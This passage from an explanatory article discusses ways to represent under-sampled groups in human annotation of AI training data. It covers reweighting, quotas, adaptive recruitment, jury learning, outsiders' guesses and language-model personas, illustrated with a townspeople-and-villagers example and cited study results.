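PAIR did not clearly help with hate speech, which made up only 16.7 percent of the labels. For some sizes of shift, the representative set had the worst calibration of the four. The simulation may be partly responsible. Suppose none of the original annotators called a tweet hateful and the shift is 20 points. Type A's chance of calling it hateful stays at zero because it can't go lower, while type B's rises to 20 percent. The average is then 10 percent in the representative set and 7 percent in the skewed one. The skewed set looks better because the calibration score uses the original zero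 as the correct answer. On tweets that 40 to 60 percent of the original annotators had called hateful, where this can't happen, PAIR seemed to help.

The main limitation is that both groups were simulated. The researchers knew each annotator's type, and type fully determined how the labels differed. With real people, weighting reduces bias only if the weighting traits are related to the labels. Weighting a pool by race and gender would remove little bias if its members differ from the public mainly in their beliefs about racism. The five villagers who do online annotation work may also differ from their neighbours, and weighting would then give their unusual views more influence.

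The simulated skew was also mild. Every tweet had three type B labels, and PAIR used each of them only twice. In the 95/5 pool, each villager's label would have to appear about eight times as often as each townsperson's label.

Copying labels also lowers measured disagreement, because a label always agrees with its own copies. For example, 20 percent of both groups reject the affair reply, so on a panel of three townspeople and one villager, an average of 32 percent of pairs disagree. If the villager's label appears eight times, the panel has 11 labels and 55 pairs, but 28 of those pairs compare the villager's label with itself, and the average share of disagreeing pairs falls to 16 percent. It is safer to estimate each group's rejection rate from the original labels and then combine the rates in the right proportions.

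### Recruiting more members of the group

Quotas avoid the heavy weights. If the developer recruits 70 townspeople and 30 villagers, the standard error for the hunting reply is 2.9 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for the weighted pool of 95 and 5. But the developer has to know beforehand that the difference between townspeople and villagers matters.

Quotas for the pool also don't guarantee a mix of people on each prompt. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found that five ratings per comment gave the best balance between cost and accuracy. It also cautioned that no combined label will suit every demographic group. Five people drawn at random from a pool with the right quotas will include no villager 17 percent of the time. The developer can prevent this by assigning at least one or two villagers to every prompt.

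A broad pilot can help when the developer doesn't know which groups matter. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, tested a method that starts with one:

1. A language model rates every text.
2. Randomly chosen people rate some of the texts.
3. A second model learns which demographic groups' ratings the language model predicts badly.
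4. The researchers collect more human ratings from those groups, updating the second model after each batch.
5. They use the human ratings to correct the language model's estimate of each group's average.

Mehrotra and colleagues simulated this process on existing ratings of politeness and offensiveness, with a budget of 200 human ratings. People over 50 were the hardest age group to predict. For offensiveness, the adaptive method collected an average of 25.8 ratings from them, compared with 21.6 under random sampling. The average error in the group's estimated rating fell from 5.6 to 5.2 percentage points, but the error for people aged 18 to 34 rose from 2.4 to 7.3 points. For politeness, the error for people over 50 fell further, from 13.6 to 11.2 points, and estimates for younger people again lost some accuracy. The researchers therefore present the method as a way to help particular groups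 rather than a general improvement on random sampling.

The method collects ratings based on the language model's errors, which aren't always where a developer would expect them. For offensiveness, it collected fewer ratings from Black annotators than random sampling did (6.8 against 9.0). It also uses a group's average rating over all the texts, so it would probably miss a sharp disagreement on only a few prompts.

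### Sending prompts to the right people

If only a few villagers are available, it matters a lot which prompts they label. Suppose 100 annotators, five of them villagers, label 40 prompts each, which is enough for four labels on each of 1,000 prompts. If prompts are assigned at random, the villagers' 200 labels reach fewer than one prompt in five. If the developer sends all five villagers the same 40 prompts about rural life, each of those prompts gets five villagers' labels. But the developer might not think to include the prompt about smacking.

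*Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)* (Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of assignment to collect national stereotypes. Participants rated how well known an association, such as Uruguayans being hospitable, was in their region. They could also add new associations, which other participants then rated. The software was more likely to show people associations that were about their own or nearby countries, had fewer than three ratings, or had been added recently.

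The 83 participants produced 4,789 associations in about 300 hours, or roughly four minutes per entry. HESEIA, an earlier Latin American dataset nearly ten times as large, took about 8,535 hours, or roughly 11 minutes per entry. HESEIA was partly a teacher-training project, so some of those hours served another purpose.

Between 9 and 64 percent of the associations, depending on the topic, came from people describing their own country. The researchers compare this with the 6.7 percent expected from random assignment across 15 countries. But participants could choose what to add, and many might have written about their own country anyway.

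LACES shows that adaptive assignment is practical, but it provides little evidence of how well the approach measures disagreement. Only 26 percent of the associations have two or more ratings, so disagreement can't be measured in the rest. Ivetta and colleagues suggest that the software could be changed to collect more ratings where people disagree.

### Costs and privacy

Reaching people outside the usual pools can be expensive. Part of the LACES data came from a conference workshop, where travel, food and accommodation cost an average of $450 per participant. Participants received no other payment for that session, so the figure can't be compared directly with annotators' wages.

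Weighting and targeted recruitment both require personal information about annotators. A dataset that records an annotator's village, age and occupation may identify them even without a name. Publishing only the weights doesn't fully solve this, because a weight of 6 in the example marks someone as a villager. LACES limited the risk by recording only nationality and languages. As a result, researchers can't use its data to check for differences between other groups within a country, such as religious groups.

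Adaptive recruitment can also give more work to people from marginalised groups, since they are often the people language models predict badly. Mehrotra and colleagues argue that developers should tell participants about this and pay them accordingly.

### Predicting labels the group never gave

Another option with a few villagers is to predict how they would label prompts they haven't seen. Gordon and colleagues proposed one such method, jury learning, in 2022. *Everyone's Voice Matters* describes it as letting the developer decide which people or groups should determine a classifier's answer, and in what proportions. For hate speech, the jury might include more women and Black people, who are often targeted.

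The model learns from each annotator's labels. It predicts a person's rating from numerical representations of the text, the annotator and the annotator's demographic group. In the village example, the developer could specify a jury of 70 townspeople and 30 villagers for every prompt, including the 81 percent that no villager labelled. The developer could then estimate disagreement from the spread of the predicted ratings.

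All 30 villagers' seats would still depend on the labels of the five villagers in the pool. If the pool had no villagers, the model could not learn how they differ from townspeople. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) found that models captured annotators' views better when tested on the annotators they were trained on than when tested on new ones.

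So it is important to test such models on people who aren't in their training data. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* uses jury learning as a baseline and tests it on new texts, but some of the annotators appear in both the training and test data. Good results on such a test wouldn't show that the model can represent a group with no members in the training data.

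### Asking outsiders to guess

In vicarious annotation, people say how members of another group would label an item. A developer whose pool has no villagers could ask townspeople what villagers would think of the hunting reply.

*Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) tested this with American political groups and comments on cable news videos. People said whether they found a comment offensive and guessed what supporters of other parties would say. The table compares those guesses with the labels those supporters actually gave, using the same chance-corrected agreement scores as GRASP.

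| Who guessed | Target group | Agreement between guesses and the target group | Agreement within the target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Democrats | 0.140 | 0.176 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.183 | 0.176 |
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.127 | 0.139 |
| Independents | Republicans | 0.163 | 0.139 |
| Democrats | Independents | 0.145 | 0.208 |
| Republicans | Independents | 0.171 | 0.208 |

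Independents' guesses matched Democrats and Republicans slightly better than members of those parties matched each other. Democrats and Republicans were worse at guessing each other's labels. Republicans agreed more with other people's own opinions (0.154) than with Democrats' guesses about Republicans. The agreement scores are all low, and some of the small differences between them could be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that a developer should be careful about asking a group's opponents to label on its behalf.

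The guesses can also understate disagreement within the target group. On average, 89 percent of Independents gave the most common guess about Democrats, while 82 percent of Democrats gave their own group's most common label. A developer who treated the guesses as Democrats' labels would overestimate how much Democrats agree.

One workaround is to ask what percentage of a group would reject a reply. When the only labels are accept and reject, that percentage also determines how much the group disagrees. On a five-point scale, the average rating isn't enough to determine disagreement, because a group can average 3 if everyone chooses 3 or if half choose 1 and half choose 5.

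Duan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment*, collected guesses about how people would judge the toxicity of online comments. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, used this dataset of 120 comments to compare people's guesses with language models' guesses. At least 50 members of the target group had judged each comment themselves, and the guessers never saw those judgments. The researchers also recruited 97 non-binary participants.

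People generally underestimated how many members of a group would find a comment toxic. They also made larger errors about groups they didn't belong to, especially when women guessed men's judgments. A single estimate from the GPT models was more accurate than a single person's guess for women, men and non-binary people. For women's judgments, it was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels.

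Three to five labels is a low standard, because if the true rate is 80 percent, their average is typically off by about 20 percentage points. Such an estimate could still be useful when the alternative is no information. Suppose the pool is all townspeople, and a model estimates that 60 percent of villagers would reject the hunting reply, when the true figure is 80 percent. Adding that estimate in the right proportion raises the estimated pairwise disagreement from 0.10 to 0.34, much closer to the true 0.40.

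But the models did worse for the groups most likely to be missing. Using DICES, Amin and colleagues found that one model's errors grew as the groups became more specific, and tended to be larger for less common racial groups. In the toxicity data, people were better than most of the models at identifying which comments men and non-binary people judged differently, which is close to what a developer needs to know to find contested prompts. The researchers also caution against assuming that their results extend to moral or political questions, which they did not test.

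### Giving a language model a persona

A developer can also tell a model to answer as a villager, rather than asking it about villagers. Researchers call this persona or sociodemographic prompting, and the evidence for it is weaker.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models on ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. The study gave each model a profile with one or two traits, such as gender and race, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to each of five ratings with the full spread of ratings from real people who matched the profile.

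Without a profile, the models' predictions were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. Adding profiles moved predictions, on average, closer to majority groups and further from minority groups. This shift was strongest for offensiveness, where combining two traits made it worse. The pattern appeared only in models trained to follow instructions, so Occhipinti and colleagues suggest that this training may be a cause.

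Their example of a comment criticising abortion laws shows how giving a model a persona can misestimate the spread of a group's ratings. Four real women rated the comment's offensiveness 1, 1, 3 and 5, while four men rated it 2, 2, 3 and 3. Given a woman's profile, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model put 84 percent of its probability on a rating of 1. The variance of its ratings was 0.26, compared with 2.75 among the real women. Given a man's profile, it predicted more disagreement than the real men showed.

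But the dataset has only about six ratings per text, so the study is better evidence about average errors over thousands of texts than about how much ratings vary within a group on any one text.

Other studies give little reason to rely on personas. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that adding personas often didn't significantly change how well models matched human labels, and occasionally made the match worse. Mehrotra and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that persona prompts gave the least consistent results of three kinds of prompt. For people over 50, GPT-5.2's estimate of average offensiveness was off by 28.4 percentage points with a persona and 27.9 without one.

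Simulated annotators aren't always least accurate for the same groups. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) compared personas' answers to opinion questions with those of real people and found that the answers were closest for Black personas and furthest apart for White ones. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* suggests roughly the opposite for labelling text. In *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), models matched young men from Sub-Saharan Africa least well in comparisons based on three content moderation datasets, but on a fourth, the best- and worst-matched groups varied by model. A developer therefore can't correct personas with one standard adjustment for each group.

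Asking a model for a percentage seems more promising than asking it to play a member of the group. Amin and colleagues suggest this is because predicting a group's average is easier than reproducing its whole range of opinions. But their study and *LLM-as-a-Demographic* used different texts and measures, and no published study seems to have compared the two approaches on the same prompts.

### Using estimates to guide recruitment

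When a group is missing from the pool, a developer can use estimates from outsiders or language models to decide which prompts to show that group's members first. The developer could ask a model what percentage of villagers would reject each reply, compare this with the townspeople's labels, and recruit villagers to label the prompts with the largest gaps. This costs much less than asking villagers about every prompt, and the villagers can correct the model's mistakes.

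The villagers should also label a random sample of the other prompts, because the model may fail to predict that villagers object to a reply about smacking. If they reject many of the replies the model predicted they would accept, the developer will need to recruit more villagers and show them many more prompts. Starting with recruitment makes more sense for a small community that outsiders know little about and that rarely appears in training data, since neither outsiders nor the model are likely to predict its members' views well.
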